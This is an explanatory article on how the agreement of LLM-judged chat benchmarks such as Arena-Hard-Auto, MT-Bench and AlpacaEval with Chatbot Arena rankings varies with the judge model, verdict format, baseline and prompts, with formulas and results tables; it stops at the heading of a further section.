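# How a chat benchmark's agreement with Chatbot Arena depends on the judge model

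## What does it mean for a judged benchmark to agree with Chatbot Arena?

Chatbots answer open-ended requests that have no answer key, such as drafting a letter or explaining a bug in a program. Researchers therefore often rank the large language models behind them by which answers people prefer. The best-known ranking of this kind comes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a public website where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. Votes are slow and expensive to collect, so several research groups have built benchmarks in which another language model, the judge, compares the answers. These benchmarks include Arena-Hard-Auto, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. The groups defend them with evidence that the judge's ranking of models resembles the Arena's.

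If a benchmark agrees with Chatbot Arena, a developer can use it to predict roughly where a model would rank with Arena voters. A higher rank does not necessarily mean that a model gives correct answers more often, because voters may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one.

### How the Arena turns votes into scores

A visitor to the Arena types any prompt and sees two answers side by side, from models the site picks. The visitor votes for one, calls a tie or marks both as bad, and only then learns which models wrote them. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose pairwise votes in *Chatbot Arena* because a large crowd will not apply one grading scale consistently, while anyone can pick the better of two answers.

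A plain share of wins would flatter a model that mostly met weak opponents. The Arena therefore fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that gives every chatbot one strength score s, such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a model that leads by 1 has a 73% chance. The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely, with extra weight on pairs that the site rarely shows. Each score has a confidence interval. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so models with close scores can share a rank.

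By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had gathered about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, or about 8,000 per model. A laboratory comparing ten versions of a model during training cannot wait for that many votes. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) rule out the Arena for model development because of its cost, but still treat it as a "silver standard" worth approximating. They also warn that internet users may focus more on surface features than on factual accuracy.

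### How Arena-Hard-Auto v0.1 produces a ranking

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard-Auto from 200,000 prompts that users had sent to Chatbot Arena. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, then sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, including specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. The team dropped prompts with fewer than six qualities and topics with a low average count, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. The resulting 500 prompts lean heavily towards technical problem-solving.

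Every evaluated model answers all 500 prompts. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo called gpt-4-1106-preview, compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, gpt-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The judge prompt tells it to write its own solution first, then rate the two answers on a five-point scale, from a clear win for one through rough equality to a clear win for the other. A clear loss lowers the evaluated model's score more than a narrow one.

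The judge grades each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time, because language models tend to favour an answer based on its position. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that when two answers were very similar, GPT-4 kept its verdict after a swap only 65% of the time. Grading 500 prompts in both orders takes 1,000 judgments per evaluated model.

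A Bradley-Terry fit turns these judgments into scores, as on the Arena, but with one structural difference. Arena models meet many opponents, whereas here every comparison includes the baseline and no two evaluated models ever meet. The fit then reduces to

s(model) − s(baseline) = ln(w / (1 − w))

where w is the model's weighted share of wins against the baseline. The leaderboard shows this share as a percentage, and the baseline sits at 50 by construction. For the confidence intervals, the team resamples the judgments 100 times and recomputes the scores each time. On the leaderboard in the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 79.3 and GPT-4o 79.2, each give or take about two points, so the benchmark cannot tell them apart. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 4.6. Grading one model costs about 20 dollars.

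MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and GPT-4 usually scores each answer on its own, out of ten. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline. Its length-controlled version uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

### Agreement on verdicts and agreement on rankings

The use of judge models rests largely on the 2023 MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues. In it, 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast around 3,000 votes comparing answers from six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 picked the same answer as a human in 85% of cases, while two humans agreed in 81%. Including ties, the figures on first-turn questions fell to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random guessing. On a sample of 3,000 Arena votes, GPT-4 matched the voter 87% of the time without ties and 64% with them. Others quoted the study's result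 as "over 80% agreement", although it describes a judge and chatbots from early 2023.

These percentages measure verdict-level agreement, which is how often a judge and a human pick the same answer in a single comparison. They depend strongly on the models compared. In the same study, GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unevenly matched ones, so a sample with many uneven pairs makes any judge look more reliable.

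Arena-Hard-Auto needs ranking-level agreement, meaning that the judge's order of models matches the order from human votes. Agreement on individual verdicts doesn't guarantee agreement on rankings, or the reverse. Suppose voters prefer model A to the baseline 70% of the time and model B 60% of the time, and a judge flips one verdict in five at random. The judge agrees with voters on only 80% of verdicts and gives A 62% and B 56%, which is still the right order. Now suppose voters prefer A 52% of the time and B 50%. A judge that makes no mistakes about A, but wrongly counts an extra 3% of B's comparisons as wins, matches voters on more than 98% of verdicts and puts B first. Random errors mostly cancel over 1,000 judgments, but a consistent bias does not, such as a judge's preference for a certain style or a certain developer's models.

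### Five measures of agreement

Spearman correlation compares the places that models hold in two rankings. With n models, no ties, and d for the difference between a model's two places,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Kendall's tau counts pairs instead. If C pairs stand in the same order in both rankings and D pairs stand in opposite orders,

τ = (C − D) / (n × (n − 1) / 2)

If the Arena ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and a benchmark ranks them A, C, B, D, E, two models have moved by one place each, so Σd² is 2 and Spearman is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Of the ten pairs, nine keep their order and one reverses, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The same swap gives different values on the two measures, so a Spearman value from one paper is not comparable with a tau from another.

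Both formulas treat a hair's-breadth lead and a landslide alike. Li and colleagues therefore add measures that use the confidence intervals. Separability concerns the benchmark alone:

separability = pairs with non-overlapping intervals / all pairs

Confidence agreement brings in the Arena. A pair scores +1 if the benchmark and the Arena both separate the two models with confidence and in the same order, −1 if both separate them in opposite orders, and 0 if either one cannot separate them. The average over pairs is

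confidence agreement = (same order − opposite order) / pairs counted

In the example, suppose the Arena separates all ten pairs and the benchmark separates seven, including the swapped pair B and C. Six pairs score +1, one scores −1 and the other three score 0, so confidence agreement is 5/10 = 0.5. If the benchmark's intervals for B and C had overlapped, that pair would also have scored 0 and the result would have been 0.6, so confidently ordering a pair wrongly lowers the score more than failing to separate it.

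Li and colleagues describe confidence agreement as an average over all pairs, but the launch post on Arena's website describes an average over only the pairs that the reference ranking can separate. The published numbers fit the narrower rule. In the paper, MT-Bench separates 22.6% of pairs but has a confidence agreement of 26.6%, which an average over all pairs could not produce. Arena-Hard-Auto's agreement of 90.9% likewise exceeds the 85.8% of pairs that the Arena separates. In the five-model example both rules give 0.5, but if the Arena separated only eight pairs, including the same seven, the narrower rule would give 5/8, or 0.625. The headline figures therefore cover only the pairs that voters have already told apart clearly, and leave out the close contests where a developer may most want help.

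The pair rank Brier score treats the benchmark as a forecaster. Resampling the benchmark's judgments yields a probability p that the first model of a pair is the weaker one. The outcome o is 1 if the Arena ranks it as weaker and 0 otherwise. Over N pairs,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

A lower loss is better, and always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.25. Suppose one benchmark gives an order a probability of 0.6 and another gives the same order 0.9. If that order is correct, their losses are 0.16 and 0.01. If it is wrong, their losses are 0.36 and 0.81.

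These measures can differ widely for the same benchmark. On the 20 models that Li and colleagues used, MT-Bench has a Spearman correlation of 0.899 with the Arena but a confidence agreement of only 26.6%. Its confidence intervals are so wide that most of the order it gets right could be due to chance.

### What the 98.6% figure refers to

Li and colleagues report "98.6% correlation with human preference rankings" in their abstract, but the same paper also gives 90.9% for the same judge and the same 500 prompts. The figures differ because of which Arena ranking serves as the reference and whether the scores are adjusted for style.

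| Arena ranking used as reference | Benchmark scores | Confidence agreement | Spearman | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, all prompts | Unadjusted | 90.9% | 0.932 | 0.800 |
| English, hard prompts | Unadjusted | 98.6% | 0.967 | 0.874 |
| English, hard prompts, style-controlled | Unadjusted | 94.4% | 0.949 | 0.853 |
| English, hard prompts, style-controlled | Style-controlled | 98.6% | 0.986 | 0.937 |

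The hard-prompts ranking uses only votes on demanding Arena prompts, so it is a fairer match for a benchmark made of difficult prompts, as Li and colleagues say. The correlation and the confidence agreement are both 98.6% only when the benchmark and the Arena ranking both use style control. For the overall English ranking, which most people would take "the Arena" to mean, the figure is 90.9%.

Style control is an addition to the Bradley-Terry fit. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add terms for the difference between two answers in token length (tokens are the word fragments that models process) and in their use of headers, bold type and lists:

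P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B) + γ·z))

Here z holds the style differences and γ their estimated effects on the vote. Each difference is relative, (A − B)/(A + B), so 520 tokens against 500 is a small difference and 40 against 20 is a large one. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. The team acknowledges that the analysis is observational, so if an answer is longer because it contains a useful explanation, the regression can subtract real quality.

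Judges respond to style too. When Li and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B to explain things in as much detail as possible, its Arena-Hard-Auto score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7. If voters and the judge both reward length, their rankings can agree partly for that reason. In the last row of the table, agreement stays high after the adjustment removes the measured style effects from both rankings, which is evidence that these effects don't explain all of the agreement. But the judge and the voters may share preferences that nobody measured, and the high agreement is not evidence that they reward correct answers.

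### A validity claim belongs to a configuration

An agreement figure such as 90.9% applies to one combination of prompts, judge, judge prompt, baseline, aggregation method and evaluated models, compared against an Arena ranking from 13 April 2024. If any of these changes, the agreement must be measured again.

The choice of prompts makes a large difference to agreement. When Li and colleagues replaced their curated prompts with two random samples of 500 Arena prompts and kept GPT-4 Turbo as judge, confidence agreement was 57.5% and 66.1%, compared with 84.2% for the curated prompts. The curated set usually reaches 90.9%, and it probably scored lower in this test because the judge saw each pair only once, with the baseline's answer first. The judge matters too. In the paper's comparison of four judges, replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus lowered agreement from 90.9% to 66.7%. Arena-Hard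 v2.0 later switched to other judges.

The correlation also depends on which models are evaluated, which is easier to overlook. Dubois and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and the Arena on 38 models, while Li and colleagues find 0.919 on their 20 models. *Auto-Arena* (2024), which proposes a rival method and compares benchmarks on nine models, reports 0.821 for AlpacaEval and only 0.857 for Arena-Hard. These studies use different Arena snapshots, so the differences can't all be attributed to the choice of models. But a single ranking error does lower the correlation more when there are fewer models. Swapping two neighbours lowers Spearman by 0.0015 among 20 models and by 0.017 among nine. Including both very weak and very strong models also raises the correlation, because it adds many pairs that hardly any judge would get wrong.

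Even a configuration that looks unchanged can give slightly different results. LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the Arena, reported 89.1% agreement and a Spearman correlation of 0.941 for v0.1 in the launch table of *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (April 2024). The later paper reports 90.9% and 0.932 with the same 20 models and the same Arena date. A difference of a point or two between benchmarks is therefore a weak reason to prefer one of them.

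### The Arena's own ranking is contested and moves

All these measures treat the Arena as a fixed reference, which critics dispute. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million votes and 243 models. They found that some developers could test many private variants on the Arena and publish only the best, which inflates scores because the best of many noisy results is partly luck. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. They also found that the site had silently retired 205 models, compared with 47 on its official list of retired models. Retiring models makes Bradley-Terry scores less reliable when the mix of prompts changes over time, because old votes then no longer reflect how models compare today. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits models to the Arena, and they disclose this.

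LMArena, which also has a stake as Chatbot Arena's operator, replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer may test model variants, under a policy public since March 2024. It estimates that this testing gives an advantage of about 11 Elo points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. On the usual Elo scale, an 11-point lead means a 51.6% chance of winning. That would barely change a correlation across 20 models of very different strength, but it could change the order of closely matched models at the top.

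Singh and colleagues trained a model with increasing amounts of Arena data, and its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard uses a language model as judge and no human votes. This is a fair defence of the Arena, but it raises a problem for Arena-Hard, because training on Arena-style data can double a model's score there while nobody knows whether voters would see any improvement.

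The Chatbot Arena ranking also changes when its operators redefine it. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended style control to emoji and emotional tone, and each adjustment creates another ranking to compare a benchmark against.

Voters also change, though this may do little harm to the rankings. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tracked 1.26 million votes on unchanged models between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But the stronger model's share of the decisive votes, which mainly determine a Bradley-Terry ranking, showed no trend in 2024, when most of the voting took place. First place is less stable. Chen and colleagues cite 2026 work by Huang and colleagues in which removing a handful of votes changed which model came first.

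## How much does agreement change when GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or an open model grades the same benchmark?

In a 2024 comparison of four judges, Li and colleagues found that changing the judge could lower Arena-Hard-Auto's agreement with Chatbot Arena from about 91% to 66%, even with the same prompts, answers and baseline model. A later study that evaluated almost the same models found much smaller gaps between the best judges, including an open judge that nearly matched GPT-4 Turbo when it only had to name the better answer. Agreement also depends on the form of verdict the benchmark asks for and on the baseline model.

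### Four judges on the same answers

The four judges were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, an open model. Each graded the same 20 models' answers to the 500 prompts, with gpt-4-0314 as the baseline. Li and colleagues compared each judge's ranking with the Arena's English ranking of April 2024.

| Judge | Confidence agreement | Spearman | Separability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
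| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.9% | 0.932 | 87.4% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.8% | 0.952 | 82.1% | 0.064 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.7% | 0.770 | 83.7% | 0.170 |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.6% | 0.705 | 81.6% | 0.196 |

With 20 models, a Spearman correlation of 0.932 means that a model's benchmark rank typically differs from its Arena rank by about two places (root-mean-square). The 0.770 with Claude 3 Opus as judge corresponds to a difference of about four places.

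GPT-4 Turbo scores six points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro on confidence agreement, but Gemini's ranking has a slightly higher Spearman correlation with the voters' ranking and a lower (better) Brier score. GPT-4 Turbo probably leads on confidence agreement because it separates more pairs with confidence, 166 of 190 compared with Gemini's 156, and undecided pairs score 0. The difference of ten pairs is about 5% of the total, close to the gap in confidence agreement. Combining the two judges' verdicts gave 91.5%, barely more than GPT-4 Turbo alone.

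Claude and Llama appear to confidently reverse the Arena's order on more pairs than GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini do, so indecision does not explain their low figures. The published figures suggest that confidence agreement is an average over only the 163 pairs that the Arena separates. If so, Claude's 66.7% means that it orders about 109 more of these pairs correctly than it confidently reverses. Claude separates 159 pairs in total, and at most 27 of them can be pairs that the Arena leaves undecided, so at least 132 are among the 163. A surplus of 109 from 132 pairs requires about 12 reversals, and more if Claude separates more of the 163. The same arithmetic gives at least 11 confident reversals for Llama, but at most seven for GPT-4 Turbo and at most nine for Gemini.

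More prompts would probably not remove these reversals, because the confidence intervals already account for variation between prompts. Claude and Llama consistently ranked some models higher than voters did. They may still judge correctness well, because the voters may have been wrong.

Li and colleagues also used Llama 3 70B instead of GPT-4 Turbo to select the prompts. On ten of the 20 models, confidence agreement was 86.0% with Llama 3 70B's prompts and 88.4% with GPT-4 Turbo's. Llama 3 70B was therefore nearly as good at picking useful prompts, although it was much worse at predicting Arena votes as a judge.

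### How certain the gaps are with 20 models

A correlation across 20 models is a rough estimate, since a different 20 would have given a different value. The Fisher transformation gives an approximate margin of error. It converts a correlation r into

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), or 0.243 for 20 models. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives these 95% intervals:

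| Judge | Spearman | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.932 | 0.83 to 0.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.952 | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.770 | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.705 | 0.38 to 0.87 |

The intervals are only approximate because the method treats the models as independent draws from a larger population, but several of the 20 are versions of the same GPT or Claude model.

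These figures don't show that Gemini is a better or worse judge than GPT-4 Turbo. The comparison between GPT-4 Turbo and Claude is less clear because their intervals overlap between 0.83 and 0.90. The two judges differ by 0.65 on the z scale. If each judge had graded its own random set of 20 models, the standard error of that difference would be 0.34, so the gap would be 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

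But all the judges graded the same models, and the test should take account of that. Suppose voters like one model for its short, friendly replies, which count for little on technical prompts. Both judges would probably rank it too low, and both correlations would fall, but the difference between them would hardly change. A paired test removes this shared error:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

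Here A and B are the two judges' transformed correlations. As an illustration, if the errors in A and B had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference would fall from 0.34 to 0.24, and the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and Claude would be 2.7 standard errors instead of 1.9.

Researchers can run a paired test by resampling the models. They draw 20 models with replacement, compute each judge's correlation with the Arena, and subtract one from the other. After several thousand draws, they check whether the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero. This requires each judge's score for every model, since the summary figures don't show how much the judges' errors overlap.

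Judges newer than the 2024 models also differ widely in agreement. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five such judges graded nine models, and Kendall's tau with human votes ranged from 0.167 to 0.889.

### Twelve judges on nearly the same models

In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) separately tested the effects of the judge, the prompts, the form of verdict and the scoring method. Their 12 judges were four OpenAI models and eight open models, with no Claude or Gemini. They evaluated 18 of the 20 models in Li and colleagues' study, all but an early GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-70B-Chat, which makes the two studies easier to compare. They reused existing answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts and the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, and compared the resulting rankings with the Arena ranking of 30 July 2024.

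In the main comparison, each judge compared every pair of models directly, rather than comparing each model with a baseline. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders and picked the better one each time. This takes 153,000 verdicts per judge on the Arena-Hard prompts. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the verdicts then produced a ranking.

| Judge | Spearman, Arena-Hard prompts | Kendall's tau, Arena-Hard prompts | Spearman, AlpacaEval prompts |
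|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.944 | 0.804 | 0.884 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.938 | 0.843 | 0.911 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.934 | 0.817 | 0.901 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.841 | 0.686 | 0.486 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.810 | 0.673 | 0.682 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.744 | 0.595 | 0.525 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.666 | 0.556 | 0.635 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.664 | 0.569 | 0.492 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.637 | 0.490 | 0.276 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.408 | 0.294 | 0.255 |
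| Llama 2 7B | 0.284 | 0.184 | −0.129 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.276 | 0.177 | 0.148 |

GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B agree with Chatbot Arena about equally well when they judge the Arena-Hard prompts. GPT-4o has the highest Spearman correlation of the three but the lowest Kendall's tau. Of the 153 pairs of models, GPT-4 Turbo ranks 12 in the opposite order from Chatbot Arena, Llama 14 and GPT-4o 15. With only 18 models, these differences are too small to justify choosing one judge over another.

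GPT-4o mini reverses the Arena's order for 25 pairs of models, about twice as many as GPT-4 Turbo. The two weakest judges have a correlation of 0.28, which unrelated rankings of 18 models would often produce by chance. A larger model is not always a better judge. Qwen 2.5 72B is slightly larger than Llama 3.1 70B but agrees less with the Arena on both sets of prompts.

A good open judge also saves money. Gao and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 70B costs 5 cents per million tokens, compared with 5 dollars for GPT-4 Turbo. The Llama estimate covers only electricity, not hardware, so the real saving is smaller.

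The judges rank in a similar order on the AlpacaEval prompts. The ranks in Gao and colleagues' table give a Spearman correlation of about 0.90 between the two orders, although their text reports 0.98. The main exception is Qwen, which falls from fourth to eighth. These results use AlpacaEval's prompts without its fixed baseline or length correction, so they don't show how AlpacaEval 2's results would change with a new judge.

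Gao and colleagues also checked whether the judges with the most accurate individual verdicts produce the best rankings. Using AlpacaFarm, a dataset with human preferences between answers from 22 systems, they ranked the 12 judges by how often each matched individual human choices, and again by how well each judge's combined verdicts reproduced the human ranking of the systems. The two orders differed substantially, and the second was much closer to the order of judges from the Arena comparison. A team that picks a judge by its accuracy on single verdicts may therefore not get the one that best predicts the Arena's ranking of systems.

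### The form of the verdict changes which judge looks best

Besides asking judges to name the better answer, Gao and colleagues tried five-point verdicts, as in Arena-Hard-Auto, and separate scores for each answer, as in MT-Bench. For the pairwise forms, they compared each model either with every other model or only with gpt-4-0314. When they converted five-point verdicts into wins and losses, they counted a clear win as three narrow wins, as Arena-Hard-Auto does.

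The table below shows the Spearman correlation with the Arena on the Arena-Hard prompts for the five strongest judges.

| Form of verdict and scoring | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win/lose, all pairs, Bradley-Terry | 0.944 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.841 | 0.810 |
| Win/lose, against baseline, Bradley-Terry | 0.953 | 0.928 | 0.899 | 0.721 | 0.715 |
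| Five-point, all pairs, Bradley-Terry | 0.922 | 0.946 | 0.841 | 0.924 | 0.649 |
| Five-point, against baseline, Bradley-Terry | 0.915 | 0.889 | 0.810 | 0.903 | 0.635 |
| Five-point, against baseline, win ratio | 0.847 | 0.792 | 0.713 | 0.680 | 0.629 |
| Score from 0 to 9 for each answer, mean | 0.963 | 0.946 | 0.686 | 0.866 | 0.917 |

Llama 3.1 70B's agreement with Chatbot Arena ranges from 0.934 when it gives win/lose verdicts on all pairs to 0.686 when it scores each answer separately. That difference of 0.25 is larger than the 0.13 gap between the best and worst of these five judges in the win/lose, all-pairs format. Llama agrees with Chatbot Arena much more than GPT-4o mini does when both compare answers, but much less when both score answers one at a time.

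Gao and colleagues conclude that five-point comparisons generally do worse than win/lose ones, especially with open judges. But with Qwen as the judge, five-point verdicts on all pairs raise the correlation from 0.841 to 0.924. They also say that Arena-Hard prompts always give higher correlations than AlpacaEval prompts, but their detailed results contain exceptions. For example, when Llama 3.1 70B scores answers separately and a Bradley-Terry fit combines the scores, the correlation is 0.884 on the AlpacaEval prompts and only 0.721 on the Arena-Hard prompts.

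If each of the five judges uses its best format in the table, their correlations range only from 0.917 to 0.963. This comparison is too generous because each judge's format is chosen after seeing the results. Still, it suggests that part of the apparent difference between judges comes from a mismatch between judge and format. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) draw on the same idea in *JudgeArena*. Their software runs AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench with interchangeable judges, and they report that open judges with tuned settings match or outperform closed ones on human preference datasets.

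### Could the format explain Llama's poor result in 2024?

Li and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena as a judge was 0.705, which was 0.227 lower than GPT-4 Turbo's. Their judges compared each model's answers with a baseline's on a five-point scale, and the results were fitted with a Bradley-Terry model. Gao and colleagues used the same format and found that Llama 3.1 70B was 0.079 behind GPT-4 Turbo. The gap fell to 0.029 when judges gave only win/lose verdicts against the baseline, and to 0.004 when they gave win/lose verdicts on all pairs of models.

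The format accounts for almost all of Llama's deficit in the later study, but that deficit was only a third as large as the 2024 gap. If the format had hurt the older Llama as much, it would explain about a third of the 2024 gap. The rest could come from differences between the judges, since the later study used Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 3 and a different version of GPT-4 Turbo.

The judge prompts also differed. Arena-Hard-Auto's prompt has the judge write its own solution before comparing the answers, while Gao and colleagues' judges wrote so little that the team ignored their output when estimating costs. Writing a solution first may help a strong judge more than a weak one, because a weak judge may grade against a wrong solution of its own. Rerunning Llama 3 70B with win/lose verdicts on the 2024 answers would show how much the format mattered.

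With five-point verdicts, Llama 3.1 70B's lowest agreement is 0.713 when models are ranked by win ratio. That is too low an estimate for Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses a Bradley-Terry fit that gives 0.810. When every comparison includes the same baseline, the two methods should rank the models alike if they weight the verdicts alike. Part of the drop to 0.713 therefore probably comes from how the win ratio counts clear wins rather than from Llama's judgment.

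Weak judges may also lose some agreement because they fail to follow the requested format, rather than because they judge poorly. Gao and colleagues assigned a random verdict when a judge did not return one in the requested form. They suggest that open models do worse with five-point verdicts because they are less able to follow complex instructions. Occasional random verdicts would mostly cancel out over hundreds of prompts, so they could explain a large loss of agreement only if they were very common or more frequent for some evaluated models than for others.

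The judge's instructions also affect how often it picks the correct answer, which is separate from its agreement with the Arena. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) gave judges pairs of answers from the same model, one verifiably correct and one incorrect, so guessing would score 50%. The tasks covered general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following.

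| Judge | Correct picks with the Arena-Hard judge prompt | Correct picks with the AlpacaEval judge prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63% | 59% |

Changing the judge prompt made a nine-point difference for Claude 3.5, more than the largest difference between judges given the same prompt. On mathematics alone, its accuracy was 86% with the Arena-Hard prompt and 63% with the AlpacaEval prompt. The Arena-Hard prompt's instruction to solve the task first probably helps most where the judge can check an answer against its own result. It doesn't necessarily bring the judge closer to Arena voters, who may not check the answer at all.

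### Agreement falls sharply among closely matched models

Easy pairs raise the correlations of even the best judges, but developers often want to compare two versions of the same model, which may differ very little.

Gao and colleagues tested how judges handle such close contests by computing Kendall's tau only on pairs whose Arena scores differed by less than a threshold. They left out pairs with overlapping Arena intervals, so voters could tell every remaining pair apart. As they lowered the threshold, agreement fell sharply for almost all combinations of judge and format.

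With GPT-4o as judge on the AlpacaEval prompts, agreement fell by 25 points for pairs of models about 40 Arena points apart. Qwen 1.5 72B and gpt-4-0314 were separated by roughly that much. On the usual Elo scale, the stronger model in such a pair wins about 56% of votes. If the 25 points are 0.25 in Kendall's tau, a fall from 0.75 to 0.50 would double the share of reversed pairs from one in eight to one in four.

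Two judges that each have a correlation of 0.94 with the Arena may agree with it on all the easy pairs but disagree with each other on the close ones. A developer who replaces GPT-4 Turbo with Llama 3.1 70B could therefore keep almost the same overall correlation but get a different answer about which of two training runs is better.

### The baseline model matters about as much as the judge

Gao and colleagues noticed that agreement also depends on the baseline. With most strong judges, a stronger baseline gave a lower correlation with the Arena. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) examined this on a larger scale with Arena-Hard v2.0, which has 500 difficult prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts.

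The study used each of 22 recent models in turn as the baseline for the others. Five open models served as judges, the largest being DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 235B. Each judge also compared every pair of models to produce a ranking that needs no baseline. These comparisons took about 866,000 verdicts in total. The human reference was the Arena's text leaderboard in September 2025.

The table shows Kendall's tau with the Arena for four of the 22 baselines. OpenAI's o3 came first in DeepSeek-V3's all-pairs ranking of the 22 models.

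| Baseline | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen3 235B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all pairs) | 0.495 | 0.514 | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.333 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.581 | 0.543 | 0.495 | 0.438 | 0.410 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.514 | 0.590 | 0.495 | 0.419 | 0.305 |
| o1 | 0.476 | 0.505 | 0.410 | 0.467 | 0.333 |
| o3 | 0.324 | 0.305 | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.257 |
| Average over all 22 | 0.480 | 0.510 | 0.413 | 0.415 | 0.343 |

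When the judges compare all pairs, the best and worst judges differ by 0.181. For a single judge, the gap between the best and worst baselines ranges from 0.181 to 0.305 in the paper's summary, but from 0.16 to 0.30 in its detailed results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of judge, and often more.

It is safer to say that the choice of judge and the choice of baseline have comparable effects. The range between best and worst tends to grow with the number of options, and the study had 22 baselines but only five judges. Standard deviations avoid this problem. Across baselines, the standard deviation is between 0.042 and 0.066, depending on the judge, and across the judges' average results it is 0.065. One baseline and one judge also account for much of the spread. Without o3, the range across baselines falls to between 0.13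 and 0.20. Without Qwen3 8B, which like GPT-OSS 20B is far smaller than the other judges, the range across judges falls from 0.181 to 0.095.

A very strong baseline is poor at separating models because it wins too often. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. If two models lose to the baseline by the same margin on a prompt, that prompt cannot help rank them. With o3 as baseline, a pair of models received different verdicts on only 45% of prompts on average, compared with 61% for o3-mini, the most informative baseline. Very weak baselines have the same problem because nearly every model beats them.

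Similar models are hard to rank because prompts on which they get the same verdict don't help separate them. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts where their verdicts differ. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a one-sided sign test needs 617 such prompts to detect this difference 80% of the time. With o3 as baseline, verdicts differ on only 45% of prompts, so the benchmark would need about 1,370 prompts in total. Even with the most informative baseline, it would need about 1,010, more than the 750 it has.

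Every tau in this study is lower than the 0.80 that Li and colleagues reported for the original Arena-Hard-Auto. A tau of 0.80 means one pair of models in ten is reversed, and a tau of 0.51 means about one in four is. The 22 models are probably closer in strength than the 20 from 2024, which ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to Llama-2-70B-Chat. But the prompts, the judges and the Arena ranking also changed, so the drop has no single explanation.

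The baseline can also change which judge agrees more closely with the Arena. Qwen3 235B agrees more closely than GPT-OSS 20B when o1 is the baseline (0.467 to 0.410), but less closely when Gemma 3 27B is the baseline (0.419 to 0.495). Li and colleagues compared their four judges using only gpt-4-0314 as the baseline, so the order of those judges might have been different with another baseline.

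## Do newer and more capable judges agree better with Arena voters?

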